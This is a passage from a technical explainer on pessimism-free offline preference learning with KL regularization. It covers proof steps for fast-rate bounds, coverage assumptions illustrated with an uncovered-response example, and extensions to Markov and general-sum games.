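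1. At each equilibrium, τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the win rate of y against the equilibrium policy, plus a constant. Subtract the equation for π* from the one for π̂, multiply by v(y) and sum over all responses. The constants disappear because v sums to zero.
2. The left-hand side is now τ times the KL divergence between the two policies, added up in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the KL divergence, this is at least τd².
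3. The right-hand side is M̂(v, π̂) − M(v, π*). Since π̂ = π* + v, it equals M̂(v, v) plus M̂(v, π*) − M(v, π*).
4. M̂(v, v) is zero. By the sum rule, it equals half the square of the sum of v.
5. What remains is at most ds. So τd² ≤ ds, and d ≤ s/τ.

The bound doesn't depend on errors on pairings that don't involve π*. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for any two-player zero-sum game. The policies differ by an amount proportional to s, and the resulting loss grows with s². With least squares, the average squared error shrinks as 1/N, which gives the fast rate. The proof for pessimism bounds the loss by the estimation error rather than its square, and that error shrinks only as 1/√N.

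The fast-rate bound grows as the penalty weakens. Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 1,000. If the coverage coefficients are equal and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls below √(C/N) only when N exceeds about C/τ⁶, which is a million times C for τ = 0.1.

### Coverage is still an assumption

These results remove pessimism from the algorithm, but they still assume unilateral coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ equal probability, τ is 0.1 and the data again contain no comparisons with y₃. Least squares may choose a function under which y₃ always beats the others, since nothing in the data contradicts it. The learned policy then chooses y₃ about 99% of the time. If y₃ in fact always loses, y₁ beats this policy more than 99% of the time, whereas y₁ beats the unrestricted pessimistic policy only 75% of the time.

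The problem disappears if the reference policy never gives y₃. Zhang and colleagues allow only responses that the reference policy can produce, so neither player can then use y₃. This restriction resembles Gupta and colleagues', but it also applies to the learner.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/N rate to multi-step tasks, again under unilateral coverage. The method works backwards from the last step, fitting values by least squares and solving a penalised game at each state. The paper describes the reference policy as implicit pessimism, because an action with almost no reference probability gets almost none in the learned policy, whatever its estimated value. However, the strength of this effect depends on the penalty. In a one-step preference game with τ = 0.1, the learner can multiply the odds between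 two responses by up to 22,000, so a response with a reference probability of one in 10,000 can still become the most common one.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* extends the 1/N rate to Nash equilibria in one-step games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. The errors cancel because the players choose independently, and the proof doesn't need the game to be zero-sum. For coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices, the errors no longer cancel and the rate returns to 1/√N. These equilibria are easier to compute, whereas the method that achieves the 1/N rate assumes that a solver for Nash equilibria is available.

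The paper also replaces the usual coverage condition with one that developers can check. The data must cover each player's deviations while the others follow the known reference policy, rather than an unknown equilibrium. This change introduces a factor of e^(m/τ) into the bound for m players, which is about 485 million for two players and τ = 0.1. The condition can still be very hard to meet. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, a response with a probability of one in a million makes the coefficient at least a million.

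Unrestricted pessimism suits a developer who wants the policy with the best guarantee against every possible rival, though that guarantee may be very weak. Restricted pessimism suits one who mainly wants a new model that rarely loses to anything resembling the existing data. The methods without pessimism suit a developer who already has unilateral coverage and wants to find the penalised equilibrium from as few comparisons as possible.
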